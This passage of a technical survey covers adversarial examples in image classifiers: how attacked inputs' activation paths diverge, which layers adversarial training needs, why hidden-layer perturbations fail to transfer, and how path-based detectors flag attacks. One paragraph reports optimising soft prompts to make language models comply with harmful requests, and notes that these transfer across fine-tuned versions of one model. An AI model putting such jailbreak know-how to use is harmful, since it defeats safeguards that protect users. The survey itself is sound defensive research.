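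A direct test would be to copy the boundary map's activations from the original panda image into the network while it processes the attacked image. If the label returned to "panda", that would show the map was responsible for at least part of the error. Neither study reports this test.

In their 2018 study, Liu and colleagues also tested the attacked panda image on VGG-16, a 16-layer network that the attack had not been designed for. VGG-16 labelled it as a beagle with a probability of only 0.46, and the second expert found no clear merging point. A feature map that normally detects a beagle's black nose had responded to the panda's black ear. VGG-16 still labelled 22.4% of the attacked images correctly, so Liu and colleagues had over 200 failed attacks, but their case studies include none of them.

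### How often paths part and merge

Cao and colleagues also searched for the pattern automatically. At each layer i, they calculated

d(i) = ‖z_attacked − z_original‖ − ‖z_attacked − z_target‖,

where z_target is the path of a clean image from the wrong class. This number rises as the attacked path moves away from the original's and toward the target's. They counted a diverging-merging pattern only if d rose at every one of the last eight layers and ended at its maximum.

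For each misclassified attacked image, researchers ranked 20 clean images from the wrong class by how closely their paths matched its path. Across 100 ImageNet classes, the five closest matches contained an average of 0.209 patterns, which means patterns appeared in about 4% of comparisons. The share was about 8% for pandas and 13% for pizzas, the highest of ten classes tested separately.

The rule is strict, because one small dip in eight layers disqualifies a path. If each layer were equally likely to raise or lower d, eight rises in a row would happen only 0.4% of the time. The pattern is therefore probably not due to chance alone, but the clean merger in the panda case isn't typical of attacked images.

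The experiment was meant to compare extraction methods, and methods that find more patterns score better. It can't establish that the patterns cause the errors. Running the same count on failed attacks would help, because a similar share there would mean the pattern has little to do with success.

### Paths through units that were silent

An extracted path may include units that contributed nothing to the original prediction. Suppose unit A has an activation of 1, unit B computes ReLU(1 − 2A), and the output is A + B. B is then 0, so the output is 1. If we remove A, B becomes 1 and the output is still 1. Keeping only B therefore preserves the prediction as well as keeping only A, even though B was inactive for the original image.

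Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, found originally silent units in paths for 1,000 ImageNet images that kept the top 10% of VGG-16's units. These units made up about 69% of the selection with a pruning algorithm designed to expose the problem, and about 8% with distillation guided routing, the method from *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, when all the weights started at 1. Random starting weights moved the paths further from the originally active units.

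The problem may also affect the paths that Cao and colleagues find, because they solve their optimisation in a similar way. The 2018 approximation avoids it, because an inactive feature map has a_j = 0 and so contributes nothing. Khakzar and colleagues recommend selecting units by a similar measure of contribution.

"Effective paths" keep only units that raise the predicted score, so they may be incomplete, as *Anomaly Detection Based on Critical Paths for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out. If an attack works by strengthening a unit that suppresses the right class, such a path could leave that unit out.

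### Following pixels through the network

Lyu, Pang and Wang (2024), in *Understanding the Role of Pathways in a Deep Neural Network*, extract paths without optimisation. They start from a single pixel and use the network's filters to calculate how strongly it spreads to each feature map, excluding routes that the ReLU and pooling layers blocked when the network processed the image. For each map, they record the share of the image whose strongest pathways lead to it. VGG-16 has 5,696 maps across its 13 convolutional and five pooling layers, so 5,696 numbers between 0 and 1 encode the whole path.

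One study compared 400 groups of CIFAR-10 images. Each group had an original image, a version of it attacked with FGSM, and a clean target image from the class the network assigned to the attacked version. The original's code was closer to the target's code than the attacked image's code was, even though the network gave the attacked image and the target the same label.

This may not contradict Pócoš and colleagues' finding that attacked images move toward the wrong class, because Lyu and colleagues measured the distance to one target image, not to a class, and combined all 18 layers into one number. They show the change by layer for only one group, in which a deer image moved gradually away from its original path and toward that of an aeroplane image. Calculating the 400 distances separately for each layer would show whether that example is typical.

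The code may also reflect little of what the filters have learned. Before following a pixel, the method adds 1 to every filter weight, so a suppressing weight of −0.1 becomes 0.9 and an exciting weight of 0.1 becomes 1.1. When the original weights are this small, excitation and suppression become nearly indistinguishable, and a route's strength depends mostly on which units are active.

### Activation Profiles

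To find the layer worth examining, Cantareira, Mello and Paulovich (2021), in *Explainable Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks Using Activation Profiles*, plot each image as a line across the network's layers. The line's height at each layer is a single number that summarizes the image's activations there. They compute this number with UMAP, which tries to keep similar inputs close together, and align the layers so that a class stays at about the same height throughout. They then compare the image's line with those of about 2,000 clean images.

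In a small MNIST network, a PGD attack caused a 0 to be classified as a 9. The activation paths of the original and attacked images stayed close through the second convolutional layer and had separated by the third. Four of the third layer's 16 units changed in the direction that normally distinguishes 9s from 0s. Other units changed just as noticeably but had no apparent effect on the choice between 0 and 9. In MobileNet V2, a deeper ImageNet network, an attack caused a panda to be classified as a "kelpie", a breed of dog, and the paths separated in block 15, near the end of the network.

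Cantareira and colleagues saw a sudden separation in all their experiments, but summarizing each layer with a single number can hide earlier movement. They also allowed perturbations of up to 0.3, which is nearly ten times the common limit of 8/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. They acknowledge that the units that change most may not cause the new label.

### Removing the units

Removing a unit tests its importance more directly. Two common methods, described in *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), are setting the unit's activation to zero and replacing it with its average over many inputs. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) removed the circuits it had extracted from convolutional networks and vision transformers, then measured how much class scores or accuracy fell. A drop shows that the network uses a circuit, but not that an attack works through it.

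The measured effect of removing a part also depends on what replaces its signal. *FlyHack* (2026) removed each of 604 connections, one at a time, in models of a fly's visual system, to create a standard for checking methods that search for circuits. It mainly replaced a connection's signal with averages from other stimuli, because the average for the same stimulus put some of the removed information back. Even testing every part individually can miss backups, because if two maps both detect a deer's head, removing either one may change little.

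Islam and colleagues ran a related test on attacks against a vision transformer by neutralising the affected neurons. This restored high accuracy when done only in the first layer, but left accuracy near zero when done only in the last few. The small early changes therefore mattered, even though the class token's similarity to the original fell most sharply in the last layers. Neutralising neurons in the late layers may have failed because a transformer's skip connections carry the change around them.

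Li, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding adversarial robustness via critical attacking route*, come closest to explaining why some attacks succeed and others fail. They identified units that pass the perturbation on, and constraining those units made the network more robust. Images that stimulated the units more strongly were also easier to attack. But those images may have started closer to the decision boundary, so showing that the units explain the difference would require comparing images that start equally far from it.

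## What happens when single layers are retrained or attacked directly

Comparing the activations of attacked and original images shows where they diverge, but not which layers make the network vulnerable. To identify those layers, researchers change some layers and leave the others unchanged. Most such tests suggest that training the early layers on attacked images improves robustness more than training the late ones, even though the predicted class usually changes only near the output. Other researchers have added perturbations directly to hidden activations. These perturbations can fool the network they target but rarely fool another, even one with the same architecture and accuracy.

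### Retraining part of a network

Adversarial training, which teaches a network the correct labels of freshly attacked images, normally changes every layer. Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, limited it to some layers. They divided each network into six modules, from the first convolution to the final classifier, and trained the whole network on clean images. They then reset some modules to random weights and retrained them on attacked images with the other modules frozen. They also retrained parts of an adversarially trained network on clean images.

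The experiments used two VGG and two ResNet networks on CIFAR-10 and on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with larger images. Attacks on both datasets had a budget of 8/255, with seven PGD steps in training and 200 in testing. On CIFAR-10, a network was robust only if its early modules had gone through adversarial training. Retraining just the late modules of an ordinary network on attacked images did not make it robust. Retraining the first two modules of a robust network on clean images removed its robustness but hardly changed its accuracy on clean images. In the 18-layer ResNet, the first layer contributed most to robustness, and the gains levelled off after the seventh.

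When Siddiqui and Breuel tested a 50-layer ResNet on the full ImageNet collection, the middle modules mattered too. They point out that most of the network's parameters are in the later modules, so the first ones may be too small to provide robustness for such a large dataset. But they also trained this network differently, using one-step attacks with a budget of 4/255, which may have contributed.

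Resetting single early layers to their initial weights, with no retraining, also tended to make an ordinary network harder to fool, but usually made it much less accurate on clean images. This could mean that training creates the weakness in those layers, or only that the attack had worse gradients to follow.

Siddiqui and Breuel conclude that retraining only the early layers is "both necessary and sufficient" for robustness. They report robust accuracy as curves and focus more on how the layers rank than on exact values. A later workshop paper gives exact values, which don't support such a strong claim.

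### Early and late halves compared

Bakiskan, Cekic and Madhow (2022), in *Early Layers Are More Important For Adversarial Robustness*, also trained networks in two stages, but moved the dividing line one layer at a time. They first trained a whole network, either on clean images or adversarially, then froze the layers on one side of the line and retrained the rest from scratch. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet with 20 convolutions, divided in the middle and tested with 100 steps of PGD and a budget of 8/255.

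| Early half | Late half | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 94.53% | 0% |
| Adversarial | Adversarial | 84.01% | 48.38% |
| Adversarial, retrained | Ordinary, frozen | 51.95% | 29.83% |
| Ordinary, frozen | Adversarial, retrained | 72.48% | 17.45% |
| Adversarial, frozen | Ordinary, retrained | 89.51% | 12.47% |
| Ordinary, retrained | Adversarial, frozen | 91.72% | 0% |

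The order of training matters because the half that trains last can adapt to the frozen half. When the adversarially trained half was trained last, robust accuracy was 29.83% if it was the early half and 17.45% if it was the late half. When the adversarially trained half was frozen, the figures were 12.47% and 0%. Robust accuracy was higher in both comparisons when the early half was the adversarially trained one. But the network with the retrained early half labelled only about half of the unaltered images correctly.

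Retraining a single convolution gave a similar ranking. Bakiskan and colleagues retrained one convolution of an adversarially trained network on clean images. Robust accuracy fell from 48% to 14% when they retrained the first convolution, and to 39% when they retrained the last.

However, if the later layers can adapt, they can compensate for early layers that had ordinary training. The table compares networks in which only five convolutions had ordinary training. When these were the last five, the final classifier also had ordinary training.

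| Ordinary convolutions | Robust accuracy, adversarial layers frozen | Robust accuracy, adversarial layers retrained last |
|---|---|---|
| First five | 0.21% | 43.10% |
| Last five | 29.34% | 45.81% |

When the first five convolutions were trained normally and then frozen, adversarially training the rest still reached 43.10%, not far below the 48.38% of the fully adversarially trained network. Adversarially training the first layers is therefore not strictly necessary. It isn't sufficient either, because when Bakiskan and colleagues retrained only the first five on attacked images, the network labelled just 17% of clean images correctly, little better than guessing. Siddiqui and Breuel mixed clean images into each training batch on CIFAR-10, which may partly explain why retraining early layers worked better for them.

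Accuracy can also hide what the first layers contribute. Bakiskan and colleagues froze the first five convolutions of an adversarially trained network and gave the rest ordinary training. Robust accuracy was only 1.43%, but the average loss under attack was 19.8, compared with 44.2 when the first five were ordinary too. For a confidently wrong answer the loss is

log(1 + e^lead) ≈ lead,

where the lead is the wrong class's score minus the correct one's, ignoring the other classes. So the attacks still succeeded, but on average they ended less than half as deep in the wrong region. Part of this difference could come from a network that produces smaller scores in general, because the loss depends on their scale.

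Bakiskan and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so small differences between neighbouring layers mean little, but the large gaps between early and late layers are unlikely to be due to chance.

### Why early layers matter when the class changes late

These results can be reconciled with the probe experiments, where an attack on the output left most layers' class predictions correct, because a probe shows only which class scores highest at a layer. Early layers can pass on a change that is too small to alter the probe's prediction, or that points in the wrong direction to do so, and later layers can turn that change into a wrong label.

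Siddiqui and Breuel found signs of such an early change. They mapped the activations of clean and attacked images with t-SNE after each of four blocks of a 50-layer ResNet. The two groups already had different distributions after the first block and hardly overlapped after the fourth. In an adversarially trained network, they overlapped closely throughout.

Bakiskan and colleagues directly measured how the perturbation grew from layer to layer. At each layer they divided the displacement by the size of the clean image's activations, as Chen and colleagues did, and called the result the perturbation-to-signal ratio. It rose steeply through the ordinary network and stayed much lower in the adversarially trained one. They attribute the importance of the early layers to this growth, because the perturbation can "blow up" on its way through the network unless those layers weaken it.

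Growth alone doesn't explain why it is better to stop the perturbation early. In the earlier example, a relative change of 0.01 grew by a factor of 1.5 at each of ten layers and ended at 0.58. If adversarial training stops the growth in five of those layers, the change ends at about 0.08 whether they are the first five or the last five, because the order of the factors doesn't affect their product.

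So early layers must be better placed to stop the growth, and Bakiskan and colleagues' measurements suggest the same. They plotted the ratio in decibels, so equal distances on the plot represent equal factors. The gap between the two networks widened fastest in the early layers and more slowly afterwards, so adversarial training limited the growth most in the early layers.

A likely reason is that the perturbation is easier to separate from the picture in the first layers, where it may still resemble fine noise that the network can ignore without losing useful information. By the late layers, it may have become a response to a monkey's face or a missing response to a panda's ear. A layer that suppressed such responses would also suppress them in clean images, where they are correct.

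Late layers also can't repair everything. If the early layers give a slightly altered cat and a slightly altered dog exactly the same activations, later layers can't tell the two apart. One way to measure a layer's robustness is to find the smallest changes to two images that make the layer give them identical activations. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of CNNs Layer by Layer* points out a weakness of this measure, which is that it rates a layer as perfectly robust if the layer always gives different inputs different activations, because later layers could then in principle undo any distortion.

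In practice, the later layers couldn't always correct the perturbation. When Bakiskan and colleagues froze twelve of the ResNet's 20 convolutions after ordinary training and adversarially trained the remaining layers, the network never did better than guessing. The same happened in a VGG network with only four of 13 frozen. They attribute the failure to the size of the perturbation by the time it leaves the frozen layers. But the training procedure could also be at fault, because it used the full perturbation budget from the start. If the same layers could learn when the budget was raised gradually, the failure would no longer be evidence that the perturbation had grown too large to correct.

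*First Line of Defense* (2025) instead redesigned the first layer of standard networks, giving it larger and more numerous filters followed by a pooling step that keeps only the strongest responses. Without adversarial training, these networks had higher robust accuracy than earlier architectures built to be robust, which supports the idea that early filtering helps. However, such a filter can also mask gradients, so the size of the benefit depends on whether the attacks accounted for masking.

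The amplification explanation predicts that shrinking an attacked image's early displacement would usually restore the correct label, but none of these studies tested this. One could record the displacement at the end of an ordinary network's early half, shrink it to the relative size found in an adversarially trained network without changing its direction, and have the ordinary late half compute a label from the result. If most labels became correct again, limiting the size of the early change would be enough to stop the attack. Otherwise, the explanation would fail, and adversarial training would have to help in another way, such as by turning the displacement in a harmless direction.

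The size of the early change also could not be the main cause if two networks passed equally large relative displacements to identical late halves but one was much more robust.

### Perturbations added to hidden activations

Adversarial training can protect a network against attacks on the image without making its later layers robust. *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019) found that adversarially trained networks resisted such attacks but were highly vulnerable to small perturbations added to their hidden layers. This fits the view that the early layers keep harmful changes from reaching the later ones. An attacker who perturbs a hidden layer directly can also make changes there that no permitted change to the image would produce.

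Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, asked whether such a displacement would also fool another network. They trained ten 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seed, and each reached about 95% accuracy. They then looked for a single perturbation that would make a network assign all 20 images from one class to another chosen class. They optimised the perturbation on one, three, five or seven networks at once and tested it on networks they hadn't used to optimise it.

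One version of the experiment perturbed the images, and the other perturbed the activations at layer 1, 5, 7 or 9 and let the remaining layers compute the output. The L∞ budgets were 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0.

| Place of the perturbation | Success on the attacked networks | Success on other networks |
|---|---|---|
| Image | High | Similar or slightly lower |
| Layer 1 | High | Much lower, with occasional partial transfer |
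| Layers 5, 7 and 9 | High | Little or none |

A larger budget made the attacks stronger on the networks used to create them but did not improve transfer. Optimising on more networks didn't help either.

The large budgets make the success of the image attacks less impressive. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.25 is about eight times the common 8/255, and a budget of 1.0 lets the attacker replace the original with a picture of the target class, which any good classifier would give the target label. The size of the attack can't explain why the attacks on hidden layers failed to transfer, though, because the same displacement, with the same length and at the same layer, worked in the network it came from and failed in another.

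### Different coordinates in each network

Gupta and colleagues explain the failures by the way each network arranges its activations. Write a network's score as

f(x) = w · φ(x),

where φ(x) is the activation vector for image x and w contains the weights that turn it into a score. Now take a second network whose activations and weights are rotated versions of the first network's:

φ̃(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x) and w̃ = Qᵀw.

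The matrix Q cancels when we multiply the two, so both networks give the same score to any given image. Perturbing the image therefore changes both scores equally. But adding a displacement d to the activations changes the first network's score by w · d and the second's by w · (Qd). These changes are equal only if the rotation preserves d's component along w.

For example, the two-unit network used earlier to explain margins had activations of (2, 1) for one image. Its margin was the first activation minus the second, which is 1. Suppose another network has the same two units in the opposite order. Its activations are (1, 2), and its margin is the second minus the first, which is also 1. Adding (−0.71, 0.71) to the original network's activations lowers its margin to −0.41 and flips its output. The same addition raises the other network's margin to 2.41, making the correct answer more secure.

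With many units, a random rotation almost always ruins the attack. Gupta and colleagues consider the most damaging displacement of a given length, which points straight along w, and calculate the fraction R of its effect that survives in the second network. R equals the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. It is negative half the time, in which case the attack pushes the score the wrong way, and its typical size is

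average |R| ≈ √(2 / (πH)),

where H is the number of units. For 512 units this is about 0.035, so the second network typically feels only 3.5% of the effect. The chance that R exceeds 0.2 in either direction is less than one in 10,000.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that two networks trained separately don't compute exactly the same function and may differ by more than a rotation. But in their experiments, some perturbations at layer 1 did transfer, possibly because the networks' activations have not diverged much so close to the image. This result also fits the theory.

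They also tested the theory on language models by optimising soft prompts, sequences of learned vectors placed before the text, to make one model comply with harmful requests. These prompts mostly failed on independently developed models but often worked across 13 versions of the same model, most of them fine-tuned on different data or for different lengths of time. At the layer they compared, the average cosine similarity between activations was above 0.9 for pairs of versions and below 0.05 for pairs of independent models.

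CKA, which ignores rotations, was as high as 0.99 for some pairs of independent models. Two models can therefore arrange inputs similarly relative to one another but use different coordinates, in which case the theory predicts that transfer fails. The evidence is limited because the soft prompts' success varied greatly from run to run, even on the models they targeted. A later version of the paper, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, nevertheless calls this geometric alignment the deciding mechanism.

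### Images that imitate another image's deep features

An earlier experiment seems to show the opposite. Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*, also aimed at a hidden layer, and their attacks transferred unusually well. Their Activation Attack changes an image x′ to bring its activations close to those of a target image t from another class, by minimising

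‖φ_L(x′) − φ_L(t)‖

at a chosen layer L. It takes ten gradient-sign steps with momentum, meaning that each step also uses the gradients from earlier ones. For each image, they picked the target whose activations were furthest away among the stored images of the chosen class, of which there were 100 for CIFAR-10 and 20 for ImageNet.

They created attacks on one network and tried them on a 50-layer ResNet with a different architecture. The baseline attack took the same kind of steps but used the ordinary classification loss. Both attacks had a budget of 0.07, about 18/255. The table shows how often the ResNet chose the target class.

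| Network used to create the attack | Dataset | Targeted success, baseline | Targeted success, Activation Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | CIFAR-10 | 42.53% | 75.13% |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 | 37.72% | 55.64% |
| DenseNet-121 | ImageNet | 2.25% | 2.57% |

On CIFAR-10, aiming the attack at a hidden layer raised the targeted success rate by 33 and 18 percentage points. The best layer was deep in DenseNet-121 and in the middle of VGG-19. These layers separated the classes well, but Inkawhich and colleagues did not find a conclusive reason why some layers worked better than others.

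The two studies are consistent if we distinguish the activations an attack targets from the values it changes. Gupta and colleagues added a displacement directly to the activations, so the second network received numbers that were meaningful only in the first network's coordinates. Inkawhich and colleagues changed the pixels, so the second network computed its own activations from the image, in its own coordinates.

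In the idealised pair of networks, we can see exactly why this works:

φ̃(x′) − φ̃(t) = Q⁻¹(φ(x′) − φ(t)).

A rotation doesn't change distances, so an image that comes close to the target in one network comes equally close in the other, even though the coordinates of its path would differ between the two.

This also suggests a direct test of Gupta and colleagues' explanation. One could use clean images to estimate the rotation between two of their ResNets, convert a successful displacement from the first network into the second network's coordinates, and insert it there. If the converted displacement succeeded, the earlier failure would have been mainly due to the networks' different coordinates. If it still failed, the attack probably relied on features that the second network had not learned.

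Real networks differ in what they learn, and this limits transfer even for attacks on the image. On ImageNet, the Activation Attack made the ResNet wrong on 81% of images, against 48% for the baseline, but few of the wrong labels were the one the attacker had chosen. Inkawhich and colleagues infer that the directions leading out of the correct class were similar in the two networks, but the locations of the other classes were not. The CIFAR-10 results may also overstate transfer, since both networks were trained on the same images. *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer* warns that testing only between such networks has probably made transfer look easier than it would be for an attacker without access to the target's data.

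## Whether paths can tell attacked inputs from clean ones

If attacked inputs take unusual routes through a network, a second program, called a detector, should be able to spot them by their routes. In published tests, such detectors separate most successful attacks from clean inputs. But most of those tests leave out failed attacks, so a detector may have learned to recognise the network's wrong answers rather than attacks. None of the studies below reports an attack designed to fool both the network and the detector.

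The detectors use the path across layers, which a defender can record from the finished input alone. But drawing the lines on Pardo and colleagues' error-estimating map requires a record of the attack as it runs.

### Distances to every class at every layer

In 2018, Carrara, Becarelli and colleagues, in *Adversarial examples detection in features distance spaces*, described a detector for ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier with 16 residual blocks. It takes the output of each block and averages each feature map over the whole picture, leaving one number per map. It then measures the distance d from the resulting vector h_l to a reference point p for each of the 1,000 classes:

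e_l = ( d(h_l, p_(l,1)), d(h_l, p_(l,2)), …, d(h_l, p_(l,1000)) ).

This turns the path into 16 lists of 1,000 distances each. Because the lists are the same length, the detector can compare one block with the next even though the blocks produce vectors of different sizes.

A recurrent network called an LSTM reads the lists in order. It keeps a state s of 100 numbers and updates it at each block:

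s_l = LSTM(e_l, s_(l−1)).

After the last block, a weighted sum of the state, squashed to lie between 0 and 1, gives the estimated probability that the image is attacked.

A made-up network with three layers and two classes, cat and dog, shows what the detector can use. Each cell gives the distance to the cat reference point, then to the dog reference point.

| Image | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
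|---|---|---|---|
| Clean cat | 3, 4 | 2, 5 | 1, 6 |
| Clean dog | 4, 3 | 5, 2 | 6, 1 |
| Attacked cat, labelled dog | 3, 4 | 3, 4 | 5, 2 |

At layer 3, the attacked image could be mistaken for a slightly untypical dog, but at layers 1 and 2 it was closer to the cats.

Carrara and colleagues took 1,000 images from a 2017 attack competition and used 700 to train the detector, 100 for validation and 200 for testing. They attacked each image with FGSM, BIM, PGD and an iterative FGSM with momentum, at perturbation budgets from 20/255 to 80/255. They also used L-BFGS, which searches for a small perturbation that makes the network predict a chosen class. Szegedy and colleagues used this attack when they first found adversarial examples.

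The scores in the table are areas under the curve (AUC), the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen attacked image a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Both columns use an LSTM, with cosine similarity as the distance measure.

| Attack | Reference point is a typical image | Reference point is the class average |
|---|---|---|
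| L-BFGS | 0.854 | 0.709 |
| FGSM | 0.996 | 0.811 |
| BIM | 0.997 | 0.784 |
| PGD | 0.997 | 0.784 |
| FGSM with momentum | 0.997 | 0.930 |

The best version used medoids as its reference points instead of class averages. A class's medoid is the activation vector of the training image with the smallest total distance to the others in its class. A likely reason medoids worked better is that class averages nearly coincide in the early layers, where classes overlap, so an input's 1,000 distances to them are almost identical. Medoids come from individual images and stay further apart.

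The results are mixed on whether the detector needs to read the layers in order. With medoids and cosine similarity, an ordinary network that received all 16,000 distances at once had an average AUC of 0.907, compared with 0.968 for the LSTM. With class averages and Euclidean distance, the ordinary network did better, scoring 0.885 to the LSTM's 0.769. Carrara and colleagues also don't report a detector that uses only the last block, so their results don't establish that the whole path is more informative than its end.

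Apart from L-BFGS, the attacks also made large changes to the images. Even their smallest budget was two and a half times the common 8/255, and the detector was never tested on telling attacked images from images with equally strong random noise. Some of the near-perfect scores may therefore come from detecting any large change. The lower score for L-BFGS, whose perturbations were usually smaller, is consistent with this.

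A detector with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms when attacks are rare. With its threshold set so that it missed attacks and flagged clean images at equal rates, the detector was right about 99% of the time on the FGSM-type attacks and about 80% on L-BFGS. If one image in 1,000 is attacked, a detector that is right 99% of the time will catch 990 of the 1,000 attacks in a million images but also flag 9,990 clean images, so only 9% of the images it flags are attacks. The 1% false-alarm rate is uncertain because it corresponds to only two of the 200 clean test images.

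### The same detector on faces

Massoli, Carrara and colleagues applied the method to a network that recognises 500 people in *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (2019). Each path consists of 8,000 distances, one for each of the 500 identities at each of the 16 blocks. They tested targeted and untargeted attacks separately, which revealed a weakness. The table gives AUCs for the LSTM with medoids and cosine similarity.

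| Attack | Targeted | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|
| BIM | 0.986 | 0.929 |
| FGSM with momentum | 0.991 | 0.930 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.904 | 0.599 |

The detector did little better than guessing on untargeted Carlini-Wagner attacks. Massoli and colleagues suggest that untargeted attacks usually reach the nearest wrong identity, so the distances change little. Pócoš and colleagues' distance measurements support this. A successful attack on an image near a border between classes may need to change the image's path only slightly.

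Massoli and colleagues then tested the trained detectors on a kind of attack not used in their training. It changes a face image until its deep features resemble those of another person's face, rather than aiming at a wrong label. The best detectors reached an AUC of 0.980 when the attacker chose which person to imitate. When any wrong identity would do, the best AUC was 0.700, and some detectors fell below 0.5. Detection carried over to the new attack as long as it moved the image to a distant class.

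### Class switches, autoencoders and text

Other early designs reduced the path to fewer numbers. Katzir and Elovici (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations Through Spatial Behavior in Activation Spaces*, kept only the nearest class at each layer. For each layer, they compressed the activations to at most 100 numbers and assigned the image to a class according to its five nearest neighbours among clean images. They then counted how often clean images switch class between each layer and the next. If P_l is the share that switches on reaching layer l, the log-likelihood of a new image's path is

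LL = Σ_l [ s_l · log P_l + (1 − s_l) · log(1 − P_l) ],

where s_l is 1 if the image switches there and 0 if it doesn't. The detector flags images with a low LL.

Switches are common in early layers and rare in late ones, so a late switch lowers the log-likelihood (LL) more. For example, suppose clean images switch 40%, 10% and 1% of the time at three successive steps. An image that switches only at the first step has an LL of −1.0, while one that switches only at the last has an LL of −5.2.

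Katzir and Elovici used the Carlini-Wagner attack with random target classes, and separated attacked images from clean ones with an AUC of 0.91 on MNIST and 0.92 on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, attacked images switched classes more often than clean ones through most of the network, so many of their paths move between classes repeatedly. Katzir and Elovici had expected attacked images to stay with their original class in early layers and move to the target class near the end.

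Wójcik, Morawiecki and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders*, measured how far an image is from the region that clean images occupy. They trained an autoencoder on clean activations at the end of each group of blocks. An autoencoder rebuilds unfamiliar activations less accurately than familiar ones, so its reconstruction error estimates the distance from that region. The length of the autoencoder's compressed vector shows where in the region the image lies.

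A final classifier combined the measurements from all the autoencoders. It was trained in two versions, one on examples of the attack it would face and one on clean images only. The second version is closer to the situation of a defender who doesn't know what attack to expect. The table gives AUCs for a 34-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. DeepFool, like the Carlini-Wagner attack, searches for a small perturbation that moves the input just across the border.

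| Attack | Trained on this attack | Trained on clean images only |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1.000 | 0.972 |
| BIM | 0.996 | 0.949 |
| PGD | 0.974 | 0.773 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.950 | 0.743 |
| DeepFool | 0.864 | 0.782 |

The clean-only version's AUC on Carlini-Wagner attacks ranged from 0.62 to 0.90 across three datasets and two kinds of network. Much of the success in the middle column therefore depends on having examples of the attack in advance.

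Attacks also differed in the layers where they were detectable. FGSM images left the clean region early. PGD, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner images stayed inside it for several layers and were easiest to tell from clean images in the last layers. When Wójcik and colleagues gradually increased the perturbation of individual images, the reconstruction error usually grew more than the length of the compressed vector. The images therefore moved out of the clean region more than across it, which supports the view that attacked images tend to lie where clean data do not.

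For text, Biju, Sriram and colleagues (2022), in *Input-specific Attention Subnetworks for Adversarial Detection*, built a detector for BERT, a transformer that classifies sentences, rather than for a model that writes answers. They used 11 types of attack, which swap, delete or misspell words, on ten classification tasks. The detector combines three kinds of evidence:

- which attention heads (the parts of a layer that pass information between words) BERT needs for its prediction
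- whether the prediction survives when the detector switches the needed heads in the middle layers off and the others there on
- what a separate classifier at each layer predicts, including how many times the label changes from layer to layer

The full detector classified 73% to 92% of inputs correctly, depending on the task. The layer-wise classifiers alone reached only 55% to 66%, and the choice of heads alone reached 66% to 83%. Label changes therefore added some information but were a weak signal by themselves. They were also measured in the altered BERT, after the detector had switched the middle heads, so they don't describe the sentence's path through the normal model.

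Biju and colleagues held out some attack types to test the detector on unfamiliar ones. When trained on three quarters of the types, it classified 67% to 84% of inputs correctly in the test on the remaining types. When trained on only a quarter, it classified 57% to 67% correctly. Accuracy on all types together was about as low, so they attribute most of the loss to having fewer training examples.

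### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has gone in opposite directions, toward a single number for the whole path and toward a much fuller record of it. Sun and colleagues, who compare an image with the class centres at each layer, use the former. For each class c they compute

S_c = Σ_l ω_l · cos(h_l, μ_(l,c)),

where μ_(l,c) is the class centre at layer l and ω_l is the layer's weight. If even the highest S_c is below a threshold, the detector flags the image. They leave out the last layers, where activations gather so tightly around the centres that attacked images look typical too.

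An image whose activations start close to one class and end close to another doesn't match either class at every layer. For example, a clean cat image might have similarities to the cat centre of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 at three equally weighted layers, an average of 0.77. An attacked cat image might have similarities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3 to the cat centres and 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8 to the dog centres. Both averages are 0.5, well below the threshold of 0.6855 that Sun and colleagues used.

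They tested the method on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and on attacked versions of them. The attacks used AutoPGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with a budget of 8/255. The detector caught 80.28% of the attacked images in a 20-layer network. For an 18-layer network with standard training, they report 82.8%.

They don't give the detector's false alarm rate, but another of their results sets a lower limit on it. Their system replaces the network's label with a vote among middle layers only when the detector flags an image. On clean images, this lowered the 18-layer network's accuracy from 92.24% to 80.01%, so the detector must have flagged at least 12% of them.

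Sun and colleagues use the threshold that best separates clean from attacked images, and they don't mention choosing it on separate data. This probably inflated the scores only slightly, because they were fitting a single number to 20,000 images. A more important limitation is that they tested only one attack, AutoPGD, which drives images deep into the wrong class. Other path-based detectors have had the most trouble with attacks that stop at the class border.

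*NeuroTrace* (Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues, 2026) turns each run of a network into a graph. Each point represents a feature map or unit whose activation exceeds a threshold, and stores the average, length and sparsity of that activation. Lines connect points in successive layers and carry the learned weights between them. A graph neural network then repeatedly combines each point's information with its neighbours' and labels the whole graph as clean or attacked.

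They tested this on a 20-layer CIFAR-10 network with three white-box attacks, which use the network's gradients, and three black-box attacks, which don't. Detectors trained and tested on the same attack were 96.75% to 99% accurate. One detector trained on all six attacks was at least 99.75% accurate on each. They also tested two malware classifiers with one attack each, and the detector made no errors on either.

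To test unfamiliar attacks, they trained on one group and tested on the other.

| Training attacks | Test attack | Accuracy | Attacked inputs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | FGSM | 100% | 100% |
| Black-box | PGD | 96.67% | 93.33% |
| Black-box | AutoAttack | 100% | 100% |
| White-box | Square Attack | 98.33% | 100% |
| White-box | SPSA | 98.33% | 100% |
| White-box | Structure-based attack | 98.33% | 100% |

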